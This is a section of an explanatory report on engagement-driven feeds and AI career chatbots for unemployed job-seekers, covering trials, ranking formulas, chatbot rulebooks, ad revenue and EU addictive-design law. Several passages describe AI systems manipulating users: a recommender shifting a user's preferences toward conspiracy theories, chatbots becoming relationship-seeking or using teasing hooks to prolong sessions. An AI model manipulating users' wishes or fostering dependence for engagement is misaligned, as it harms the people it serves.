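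A simplified version of their model shows how waiting can seem sensible. Suppose a graduate can take a local job at 10,000 rupees a month, which will stay open, and hopes that the portal will offer one at 14,000. Taking the local job means giving up on the portal. With n months left in the year, waiting one month costs 10,000 rupees and brings a chance q of earning 4,000 more in each remaining month. Waiting is worthwhile if

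q × 4,000 × (n − 1) > 10,000

In the model, someone who knows nothing about the portal starts with q at 1/2 and lowers it to 1/(t + 2) after t months without a good offer.

| Months without a good offer | Believed chance of one next month | Chance needed to justify waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 23% | Wait |
| 1 | 33% | 25% | Wait |
| 2 | 25% | 28% | Take the local job |

If the portal never had a good job to offer, this graduate has lost 20,000 rupees. People lose less if they learn early what a portal offers, which would explain why the priority group did better. The messages it received showed that the jobs were badly paid and far away, whereas 64% of the other registered group never received a job message. The lowest wage people would accept was also about 5% lower in the priority group than in the other group.

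The fall in employment is better established than this explanation for it. Registration with few messages raised the lowest acceptable wage by only 3.1%, which was not statistically significant.

A trial in Mozambique found a similar reaction among women. *The Gendered Impact of Digital Jobs Platforms* (Jones and Sen, 2025) reports that encouraging technical-college graduates to use job platforms had no significant effect on employment overall, but that women who took up the platforms wanted higher wages and searched less. *Barriers to search and hiring in urban labour markets* (VoxDev, 2024), a review of 80 studies from poorer countries, calls the evidence on job platforms mixed and concludes that registration alone is not enough.

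Kelley and colleagues suggest that LinkedIn may have worked better because it had better jobs or because the training gave people realistic expectations. They also note that portals often charge employers, who have the most reason to pay when a job is hard to fill, for example because the wage is low. A chatbot that praises someone's skills could also raise false hopes.

### How Compass works

Compass is an open-source career chatbot from Tabiya, a non-profit that grew out of the University of Oxford. It is meant for people whose experience would not show up on an ordinary CV. Benisis and Preta (2024), in *Exploring Compass*, describe the conversation:

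1. Compass greets the user and answers questions about the process.
2. It asks about all past work, including informal jobs, volunteering and unpaid work.
3. It asks open questions about what the user did in each role.
4. It links the answers to a standard list of skills and shows the user the result.

Someone who has run a vegetable stall might learn to describe that work as handling cash, bargaining with suppliers and keeping stock. Compass can then put these skills in a CV.

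Compass can also suggest jobs and career paths. In Baier and Meyer's *AI-supported Skills Elicitation, Guidance, and Personalized Matching*, the ranking score is how well a job fits the person multiplied by an estimate of their chance of success. A job with a fit of 0.9 and a 5% chance scores 0.045, while one with a fit of 0.6 and a 30% chance scores 0.18. Because Compass multiplies the two numbers instead of adding them, as X's feed formula does with its predictions, a dream job that the user has almost no chance of getting ends up near the bottom.

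Some evidence suggests that people search better when they know their strengths. Kiss, Garlick and colleagues (2024), in *Jobseekers' Beliefs about Comparative Advantage and (Mis)Directed Search*, gave young South Africans their results on standardized skills tests. The jobseekers shifted their search towards jobs that valued their strengths, and earned substantially more without searching harder. The World Bank's *How an AI-powered jobs tool made hidden skills visible* reports that participants in a pilot of a tool similar to Compass discovered an average of 42 skills each, about half from care, community and informal work. Compass relies on people's own accounts of their skills, which employers may trust less than a test, and a long list of skills is of little use if employers ignore it.

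### Trials of career chatbots

*AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (Baier, 2026) describes the trial comparing the Compass chatbot with human mentors. Four groups of about 1,000 young job-seekers got a mentor, Compass, both or neither. The mentors came from the same coastal communities and offered up to six half-hour sessions. Half of the Compass users also had a second conversation about putting the advice into practice. Compass had instructions to be truthful, to talk of chances instead of guarantees, and not to push people towards jobs that were easy to place them in. The guidance ended in September 2026.

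*AI-supported Skills Elicitation, Personalized Information, and Youth Unemployment in South Africa* (Baier, Meyer and Shinde, 2025) describes a planned trial with about 4,000 unemployed people aged 18 to 35 on SAYouth.mobi, a national job site. Half can use Compass and the rest do another online task. Each person also gets a short message about demand for their skills, with either only good news or both good and bad news. The comparison between messages bears directly on the Indian result, where disappointing information seemed to send people back to work. Bad news could also discourage people from searching at all. Baier and Meyer had expected first results in January 2026, but the intervention ran until June, and no results had appeared by early December.

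The University of Cape Town's trial is at an earlier stage. FynbosAI, a technology firm, demonstrated a test version of its chatbot at a workshop in March 2026, according to the university's *DPRU Hosts Design Workshop at UCT on AI for Young Jobseekers* (2026). The chatbot is built for slow connections and can suggest training or self-employment as well as jobs. The researchers will also check whether it raises expectations without improving access to work, according to the university's *UCT researcher secures global grant to test AI solutions for youth unemployment* (2026).

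Published results for other AI career tools cover plans and goals, not jobs. In a trial with 517 people, those who used an AI career coach made more progress on their goals over two weeks than those with no support, but not significantly more than those who filled in a questionnaire on similar topics (*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026)). *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports that people who reflected on their careers with a chatbot ended up less committed to their plans than people who wrote in a journal. That could be harmful, or useful for someone whose plan was unrealistic.

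### What counts as success

A feed's training data arrive within seconds or days. Whether someone has found a decent job takes months to learn.

| Product or trial | What it counts | When |
|---|---|---|
| Typical feed | Watch time, clicks, replies, return visits | Seconds to days |
| LinkedIn training | Employment | End of course, 6 and 12 months |
| Compass in Kenya | Paid work, earnings, fit with the person's own wishes, applications | 6 to 9 months (trial ends July 2027) |
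| Compass in South Africa | Interviews, job offers, employment, earnings | About 3 months |
| University of Cape Town | Employment, job search, confidence, expectations | No date announced |

Researchers in these trials judge the tools by employment, but the tools don't necessarily learn from it. The Swiss government has tested software that does. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, used past employment records to predict where each refugee would be most likely to find work. For a random half of about 2,000 cases, the software recommended a canton based on these predictions. Over three years, the other refugees were employed 22.3% of the time on average, and those with a recommendation were employed 2.2 percentage points more. Both groups had the same quotas for each canton, so the gain came from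 better matches, not from sending more people to places with more jobs. The method needs good records of who found work, which are harder to get where most jobs are informal.

Employment can also be a misleading target. The Kenyan trial counts people as employed if they did any income-generating work in the past seven days, so, like the one-hour rule, it includes people with very little work. Measuring earnings and whether the job suits the person partly corrects for this.

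Job tools may also measure success partly by how much people use them. A related trial of a chatbot in Argentina uses time spent with the chatbot as one measure of interaction quality, and also measures job search and formal employment (Baier, Malavasi and Proffen, 2026, *AI-supported Skills Elicitation and Formal Employment in Argentina*). Job Shikari charged employers for messages and did not track whether anyone applied. A company paid this way earns the same whether a message leads to a job or raises false hopes.

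### Competing with entertainment apps

Many people don't use job platforms even when they are online. More than three-quarters of the Indian graduates had internet access, but fewer than a quarter had registered with a job platform before the trial. Compass also takes effort because users must recall and describe years of work, while a feed takes no effort and is rewarding immediately. The South African trial pays people a little to complete its online task, so it may overstate how many would finish the conversation unpaid.

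Use can be high when a tool saves job-seekers work. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reports that 65% of eligible workers on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short remote jobs, tried a tool that wrote their applications. A career chatbot also doesn't need to compete with TikTok for hours of people's time, because one good conversation may be enough to help them.

It would still help to know what people give up to use it. An early plan for the Kenyan trial included a measure of displaced leisure, but the list of outcomes Baier published in August 2026 no longer includes it.

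### AI-written applications

A tool that helps one applicant may stop helping once everyone has it. Freelancer.com introduced its writing tool in April 2023 for workers on certain paid plans. Before the launch, employers were more likely to contact applicants whose cover letters closely matched the job. This link weakened by 52% after the launch, including for letters written without the tool. Employers relied more on workers' ratings from past jobs, which newcomers don't have. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring.

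Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) simulates the extreme case, in which employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers are hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. For capable young people who have never had a job, a good application may be one of the few ways to stand out.

People also send more applications when each one takes less time. LinkedIn reported 45% more applications in 2025 than a year earlier, and many people attribute much of the rise to AI. Drawing on their work in Kenya, Baier and Meyer list a related risk that AI-polished CVs will all look the same and employers will turn to personal referrals instead, which would hurt people without contacts most.

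Compass might avoid some of this by drawing out details particular to each person. On Freelancer.com, workers who spent longer editing an AI draft were more likely to get an offer, though they may also have put more effort into applying for jobs that suited them.

### Advice where jobs are scarce

Between 10 and 12 million young Africans start looking for work each year, but employers create only about 3 million formal jobs, according to *Chanua*, the Human Sciences Research Council's website for a South African career chatbot. Better advice can help job-seekers fill overlooked vacancies or find a trade with unmet demand. But firms in poorer countries don't seem to have many unfilled vacancies, according to VoxDev, so some people who gain from advice will take jobs that others would have had.

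If a chatbot ranks jobs separately for each user, it may send them all to the same few openings, and each user will then have a much lower chance of being hired than the chatbot estimated. The Swiss software avoided this because each canton had a fixed number of places. A career chatbot could do something similar by counting how many people it had already sent to each vacancy.

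## Training these products for users' longer-term interests

A company that wanted its feed to serve users' longer-term interests would have to choose a target other than how much people use it, find a way to measure that target, and train its recommender system on the measurements. Platforms have tried parts of this. Chatbot companies have written rules for how their models should treat people.

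### Choosing a target

The possible targets range from what someone thinks of a single video to how their life is going months later.

| Target | Possible measurement | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective preference | Asking "Are you glad we showed you this?" | About a day |
| Well-being | Survey of mood and life satisfaction | Weeks or months |
| Finding work | Employment and earnings | Months |

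Reflective preference is the easiest to train on because people can judge one video at a time. But they may say they want more education and less comedy than they really do. Well-being is closer to what ultimately matters, but it's hard to tell from a low score after a month which of several thousand videos contributed to it.

Employment is a poor target for a whole feed, even though it matters a great deal to users who want a job. A feed trained only to get people hired would not be rewarded for showing a good joke or a friend's wedding. Where there are fewer jobs than people who want them, it could also score well by helping its users get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people.

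A company can use one target to rank content and another to judge changes to its product. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, distinguishes the predictions in a ranking formula from the results a company uses to judge a change. Tests before a launch typically run for one or two weeks, but teams often also compare users over 6 to 12 months with a group that kept the old feed. Reflective preference would suit the formula, and well-being and employment would suit the longer comparison.

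### The paternalism objection

A company is paternalistic when it shows people what it thinks is good for them instead of what they choose to watch. This objection is stronger when well-paid engineers judge how poor people in another country spend their afternoons. Nobody proposes to re-rank the feeds of well-off retirees who watch videos all day, so the poor are held to a different standard. The engineers also know little about these people's lives and may wrongly assume that anyone who looks for a job can find one.

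Many users also have no complaint. Allcott and colleagues report that about 42% of participants in their American *Digital Addiction* experiment did not want to change how much they used their phones, although about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

The reply to this objection is that maximizing use is also a choice the company makes for its users. Engineers decide how much a reply or a second of watching counts, and even a feed that puts the newest posts first favors people who post often. A company therefore can't avoid choosing, but it may choose badly. The objection is strongest against training for an employment target, because the company picks the target, and weakest against training for users' reflective preferences, because users make that judgment themselves. Allcott and colleagues likewise favor measures that help people follow their own long-run preferences and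 leave them free to decide.

A company still influences users when it makes a setting optional, because few people change settings. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on a setting that hides how many likes a post has. Only 0.72% of people turned it on themselves, but when Meta turned it on for everyone, 35% left it on. The default mattered a lot, though most people still switched it off. A feed that ranks by reflective preference by default would therefore leave users a real choice if they could easily return to the old one.

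### When the product changes what people want

Asking people what they want is less reliable if the product has shaped their answers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a user, Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows them to him anyway, he comes to believe them and wants more.

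In the example, the first conspiracy video scores −100 by Bob's original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. A system that adds up the scores Bob would give each video when he watches it will always convert him if it plans three or more steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement have this kind of incentive, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

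A feed could change an unemployed person's ambitions in the same way. Suppose a school-leaver wants to become an electrician, spends a year mostly watching videos, and gives up the idea. The feed has failed him by the standard of his original wishes, but he may now say he is happy with the feed. A company that trained on users' later endorsement would count this as a success.

Always using people's original wishes has the opposite problem. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on what a user wanted at the start, when he approved of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would keep encouraging those ways of thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

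The paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a user's wishes should count, such as their present or future ones. Each either rewards unwanted influence on the user or is so cautious that the system should often do nothing. Training for engagement also rewards unwanted influence, so these problems don't justify keeping watch time as the target. A company could reduce the problem by asking users about their goals when they join and again some months later, then giving most weight to the goals they state both times. However, the product would then be slow to respond to users who changed their minds for good reasons.

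### Surveys, quality ratings and controls

Platforms already collect several kinds of information besides engagement. One is the item-level survey, which asks about a single post, for example whether it was worth the user's time. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop used such surveys. Few users see one, so platforms train a model to predict how everyone else would answer.

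These predictions are often weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. Wording also matters, because most people give a post four or five out of five and "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube offered mostly positive answers, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", to separate decent videos from excellent ones.

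A quality rating describes a post and is the same for every viewer. Paid raters or software might mark a video as clickbait, unoriginal or informative. Ratings can cover every post, but they can't reflect that a lesson on job interviews is useful to some viewers and not others.

User controls include blocking an account or asking for fewer posts of a certain kind. On most platforms, at most a few percent of people use controls other than following accounts. The data from these controls is still informative. When Facebook used people's dismissals of posts to predict what others would dislike, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and highly shared inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

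*Compass* (2026) explains that newer systems let users describe what they want in ordinary language. (This Compass is a system for social media feeds, not the career chatbot.) Someone could ask for football in the evening and electrical training in the morning. Participants in the 2024 workshop liked the idea but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write full sentences. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, presents ranking by stated preferences as a promising addition to engagement ranking, not a replacement.

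Surveys about people's lives as a whole are much harder to use. Large ranking changes have typically moved well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. After Facebook began to favor "meaningful social interactions", it surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 and found no difference in well-being compared with a group that had gone six months without the change.

An experiment needs roughly 6,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. It needs about 39,000 per group for an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, and about 8,400 for a rise in employment from 30% to 32%. A platform with millions of users could run experiments this large, but it would have to get people to answer a survey months later, and it couldn't work out from the results how to rank individual videos.

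### Predicting a job from early signals

A company that doesn't want to wait six months for employment results could try to predict them:

1. Follow a group of job-seekers for six months. Record what they do in the first two weeks, such as sending applications, and who has a job at the end.
2. Work out how well the early behavior predicts employment.
3. Test a new feed for two weeks and use the early behavior to predict its effect on employment.

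Suppose that 30% of people who sent five applications in the first two weeks later had a job, compared with 40% of those who sent ten. The company then adds a button for applying with one tap, and the average rises from five applications to ten. The formula predicts 10 percentage points more employment. If employers ignore the extra applications, the true gain is zero. (These numbers are invented.)

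The prediction fails because the people who sent ten applications in the first group were probably more motivated or better qualified, and the button doesn't affect motivation or qualifications. Employers' replies would be a better signal because they are harder to inflate. But any signal becomes less reliable once a system trains on it, because the system will learn to raise the signal without raising employment.

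An action that looks like a step towards work can even lower employment, as signing up to a job portal did in the Indian trial. A company that uses such actions as early signals would therefore have to keep checking its predictions against actual employment.

### Adding endorsement to the score

The simplest way to train for a new target is to add it to the ranking formula. In the earlier example of a short-video app, the interview lesson scored 0.48 and the prank 1.14. Let e be the predicted chance that the user will be glad the next day to have seen the video, and w the weight on that prediction:

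new score = old score + w·e

Suppose e is 50% for the lesson and 20% for the prank.

| | Old score | w = 1 | w = 2.2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview lesson | 0.48 | 0.98 | 1.58 | 1.98 |
| Prank clip | 1.14 | 1.34 | 1.58 | 1.74 |

The lesson moves above the prank when w exceeds the gap in old scores divided by the gap in endorsement, which is 0.66/0.30 = 2.2. For someone with an interview tomorrow, e might be 80% for the lesson, and a weight above 1.1 would be enough. The formula doesn't assume that lessons are better than pranks, so for someone who has just had three rejections and would rather laugh, e might be higher for the prank, which would stay on top at any weight.

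Poor predictions make the new term much less useful. A model with little information guesses close to the average for every video, so it might predict 38% endorsement for the lesson and 32% for the prank. The new term would then need a weight above 11 for the lesson to come first. With such a large weight, small errors in predicted endorsement would have a big effect on the rest of the feed.

### Short tests and long tests

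Several platforms have added measures based on quality or user surveys to their ranking systems. The table shows results that Cunningham and colleagues collected from company statements, leaked documents and books.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms for a random group of users | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |
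| YouTube showed "trashy" videos less | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers | Views of misinformation down 12% in 15 days | Not reported |

In the first two cases, improving quality increased use in the longer run, but a company that stopped the test after a few weeks would have concluded that it reduced use. Both companies still measured success by use, so the results show that removing junk can keep people coming back but not whether it makes their lives better.

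A feed that people endorse might also reduce use permanently, if they endorse stopping earlier. The platforms' tests provide little evidence about that possibility. One Chinese platform tried to get people to stop earlier, and late-night use went up.

### The sleep reminder that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The campaign ran as a randomized experiment from 29 April to 6 May, and Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed it in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

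The platform assigned a random tenth of its users to the campaign. When these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a fixed bonus to the scores of the reminder videos, which made a reminder more likely to appear. The bonus ended for each user after one reminder had appeared. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second.

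| | Campaign week | Following weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | Still +3.6% in week 8 |
| Total use | +2.18% | About +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no clear effect |

These are averages over everyone in the campaign group, most of whom never received a reminder. Luo and colleagues explain the rise as a loop:

1. Before the campaign, the recommender rarely showed some users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence of whether they would like them.
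2. The bonus put a celebrity's sleep reminder into their feeds.
3. Many of them responded well to it and kept using the app.
4. The recommender learned from this response that they liked celebrities and similar entertainment. It had no way of learning that they ought to be asleep.
5. After the campaign, it showed them more videos to their taste, and they stayed longer.

The contents of the feeds support this explanation. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of recommended videos and anime a 2.5% larger share, while books took up a 2.4% smaller share. Types of video that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain the most. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, did not change, though it probably would have if the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app.

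The evidence for the loop is still indirect. The shifts in content were small, with games rising from about 3.9% to 4.1% of recommended videos. The rise in the campaign week may partly reflect people enjoying the reminders. Some of the lasting effect could be habit, since people who stay up late for a week may find it harder to go to bed on time. In the American experiment, too, changes in use lasted for weeks after the payments stopped. Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or well-being.

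If the loop is the main cause, the platform could leave responses to reminders out of the recommender's training data, or show the reminder on a separate screen that it doesn't learn from. The platform should also track the effects for months. The same loop could help users if a platform briefly boosted interview lessons, because their responses might reveal an interest the recommender had never tested.

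### Written rules for chatbots

Two large chatbot companies publish the rules they train their models to follow. Anthropic released a new version of its rules for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It should not flatter them, or encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, which is a version of the reflective preference target. When someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it and show that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

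OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars the company's models from pursuing revenue as a goal of their own. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about a paid plan, and the model should answer that the free one may be enough. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also describes OpenAI's commitment to optimize replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a rule added in October 2025 discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. OpenAI gave the rule its highest level of authority, so a company that builds an app on OpenAI's models can't instruct them to ignore it.

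Both companies also warn against paternalism. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to impose its own idea of a good life, and OpenAI prefers defaults that users can change. This leaves the model to judge what is in someone's interest, usually from a single conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation. For example, a chatbot can't easily tell whether someone who writes to it every night has no friends or sees them often.

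OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its rules. It reports that newer models comply better in its published tests, which use a small number of scenarios, but part of the improvement comes from judging old models by newer rules. Short scenarios would probably miss dependence that builds over weeks, as it did in Kirk and colleagues' trial. In separate tests, they found that models were becoming more relationship-seeking, but the latest models they tested were released in 2025, too early to show whether the newest rules have worked.

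A chatbot's behavior can depart from the rules. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". These resemble the reply that kept users longest in the experiment on how chatbots respond to goodbyes, in which the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. OpenAI doesn't explain where the phrases came from, so they may have been an accident of training, and the company did correct them within weeks.

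Rules for a model also don't cover the whole product. OpenAI notes that memory and other features lie outside the *Model Spec*. The company has added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, and given the Chinese experiment, it would be worth checking whether they shorten sessions.

### What would differ for unemployed users

Surveys of people with long, empty days should ask about whole sessions as well as single videos. Some platforms already do this when the user next opens the app. If a company attaches a survey to one in every 10,000 videos, someone who watches for five hours a day will get about five times as many surveys as someone who watches for one. Asking each user equally often keeps heavy users from having more influence over what everyone sees.

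People with little else to do may also give higher ratings to the same video. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a video is worth watching if its value exceeds W, the value of what the user would otherwise be doing. A video with a value of 0.7 isn't worth watching for a busy person whose W is 1, but it is for someone without a job whose W is 0.5. A company that trained on "worth your time" answers could therefore show unemployed people worse videos and still get good ratings. Asking users which of two videos they would rather have seen would reduce this problem.

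Average results can hide effects on unemployed people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. To detect these effects, a platform would need to ask some users whether they have a job and report results for unemployed users separately. But employment status is sensitive, and the company could also use it to find the users who are easiest to keep engaged.

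Language is another obstacle. Small changes in wording can alter survey answers even within one language, so translated questions need their own tests. Facebook reported in 2019 that models based on its surveys about comment quality performed well in languages other than English, but judging whether a comment is rude or useful is different from predicting whether a job-seeker will be glad to have seen a video.

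In a language with few survey answers, the model would again guess close to the average. Suppose a company sets w at 3 after testing the formula in English. With good predictions, the English interview lesson scores 1.98 and the prank 1.74, so the lesson ranks first. If the model weakly predicts 38% for the isiXhosa version of the lesson and 32% for that of the prank, the lesson scores 1.62 and the prank 2.10. An unemployed isiXhosa speaker would then see the prank first, even though the company could announce that its feed serves people's longer-term interests.

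## Who would pay for the change, and what the law requires

Better predictions for isiXhosa speakers would take more survey answers in isiXhosa, and somebody would have to pay for them. Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising, and advertisers pay far more to reach people in rich countries.

### What a user brings in

The marketing news site PPC Land reports the figures below, which show revenue per user over three months for Pinterest and for Snap, the company behind Snapchat.

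| | North America | Europe | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap, fourth quarter of 2025 | $10.88 | – | $1.24 |
| Pinterest, third quarter of 2025 | $7.64 | $1.31 | $0.21 |

On average, Snap earns nearly nine times as much from a user in North America as from one in the "rest of the world", and Pinterest earns about 36 times as much. The "rest of the world" includes rich countries such as Japan and Australia, so both companies probably earn less than their average for that group from a user in Kenya or Nigeria.

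If people spend an hour a day on Snapchat, Snap earns about 12 cents an hour from a North American and 1.4 cents from someone in the rest of the world. Suppose it has 5 million users in each of two countries, one at each level of income, and is thinking of hiring a local team in each to run surveys and deal with harmful content. A team costs $1 million a year. (The hours, user numbers and cost are invented.)

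| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | $218 million | $25 million |
| Value of 1% more use | $2.2 million | $0.25 million |
| Extra use needed to pay for the team | 0.5% | 4% |

Kuaishou's engineers raised time spent on their main app by about 0.5% when they replaced their whole ranking system. A team in the rich country could pay for itself with a gain of that size, but a 4% gain is probably out of reach. A ranking change that makes people watch more is a much better deal for the company, because engineers develop it once and using it in another country costs little beyond the computing and data. Most of the extra $250,000 is therefore profit. The company also has few other ways to earn more in the poor country, because advertisers won't pay much to reach people who can't buy much.

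According to The Next Web, Snap's daily users rose by 5% to 493 million in the second quarter of 2026, although they fell by 7% in North America and 2% in Europe. All of the growth came from the rest of the world. Yet in late 2025 Snap had cut its spending on attracting users so that it could concentrate on markets where users bring in meaningful advertising revenue.

The calculation probably overstates what extra hours are worth. Pinterest showed 54% more adverts in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but the price per advert fell by 24%, so revenue rose by only 17%.

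Where revenue per user is low, a company also loses little money by optimizing less for engagement. If tuning a feed for users' longer-term interests cut use and revenue by 10%, Snap would lose about $4.35 a year per user in North America but only 50 cents per user outside North America and Europe. A government or charity could cover the smaller loss for 5 million people for about $2.5 million a year. Users could in principle pay for a different feed themselves, since 41 cents a month would replace all of Snap's current revenue from an average user outside North America and Europe. But payment fees could take much of that, and people without a wage are the least able to afford a subscription.

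Car makers have little to gain from advertising to people without a wage, but lenders and betting companies may profit from it. If those companies pay the most to reach people who are short of money, users who spend more hours on the app would also see more adverts for loans and betting.

### Why users can't fix this one by one

Someone who dislikes what an app does to their day can delete it, but then misses what their friends are doing there. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. TikTok users were willing to pay an average of $55 to keep their access for four weeks. When fewer other students on campus had TikTok, this fell to $39. But the same users would have paid an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off for everyone on campus, themselves included.

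These numbers roughly describe a prisoner's dilemma, where each person's best choice leaves everybody worse off. The table sets the value of nobody on campus having TikTok at zero and treats "fewer other users" as "no other users".

| | Others keep TikTok | Others leave |
|---|---|---|
| Student keeps TikTok | −$24 | +$39 |
| Student leaves | −$79 | $0 |

The −$79 is the $24 a student loses when the campus has TikTok plus the further $55 the student would lose by leaving alone. Each student does better by staying, whatever the others do, so they all stay and lose $24 each, when they would have lost nothing if everyone had left. Bursztyn and colleagues list voluntary coordination among the possible remedies. Based on the right-hand column, such coordination would probably not last, because once everyone had left, each student would want to come back.

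Students who used a product they wished everyone would lose most often gave the fear of missing out as their reason. Others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) concludes that TikTok and Instagram make these students better off by the standard measure, but worse off when the measure includes the harm to people who stay away.

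Students on a campus see the same people every day, so the trap may be stronger for them than for a 35-year-old who has lost touch with former colleagues. It could also be stronger for job-seekers if employers and friends post vacancies on the app. Companion chatbots should be easier to leave in this respect, because a private conversation doesn't depend on who else has the app.

### European rules on addictive design

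The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The European Commission, which enforces it, made a preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 over infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It made a similar preliminary finding against Instagram and Facebook in July.

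The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) and *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) both refer to "vulnerable adults" as well as minors. Neither defines the term, so it is unclear whether it covers people who have lost their jobs. The Commission considers the platforms' screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It thinks Meta needs to make changes such as turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and making its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". If the Commission confirms either preliminary finding, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

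In November the Commission went further and objected to how TikTok's main feed chooses videos. It found that the more videos people watch about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed shows. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, 2026). This finding is also preliminary, and TikTok calls it "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). The July finding has academic critics as well. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls its legal basis contestable and the decision largely strategic and symbolic.

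A second law, the Digital Fairness Act, would protect adults more explicitly. The Commission proposed it on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Companies would have to let adults turn off autoplay, streaks that reward daily use, and notifications unrelated to their own activity. They would also have to let adults turn off AI features that simulate a relationship to keep people talking, according to 张 (2026), in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, a Chinese news report on the draft.

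An off switch may not achieve much, because few people change settings. The Commission considered requiring companies to switch these features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that it rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She works for European Digital Rights, which campaigned for stronger rules. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be off until a user chose them. People who answer such consultations tend to care about the subject already, so this figure is weak evidence of what the general public wants.

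Two details of the proposal could matter for unemployed people. Continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision, so rules against unfair practices could apply even when nobody buys anything. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that vulnerability could result from personal circumstances as well as age or disability. The circumstances must be grave enough to impair someone's judgment. Long unemployment might qualify in some cases, but being out of work would not be enough by itself.

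The proposal does less to restrict advertising. The Commission's preferred option would have banned personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The published text bans profiling-based adverts only when the company is reasonably certain that the person is a minor, or when it uses especially sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. Employment status isn't on the EU's list of sensitive data, so a lender could still aim adverts at adults whom a platform believes to be out of work, unless another rule forbade it.

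The Commission expects the whole package to cost companies €678 million a year and save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time. The cost estimate covers compliance but not the revenue companies would lose if people watched less. The savings estimate depends on how time is valued, and economists who value it by wages would put little value on an unemployed person's hours.

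### Rules and rulings that protect the young

Most other recent measures don't cover adults. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the EU's proposed KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. But the KIDS Act is about children, and the Digital Fairness Act's ban on selling loot boxes (virtual packages with unknown contents) also covers only minors (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Britain plans a similar limit. France's parliament passed one for under-15s, but the Constitutional Council blocked it.

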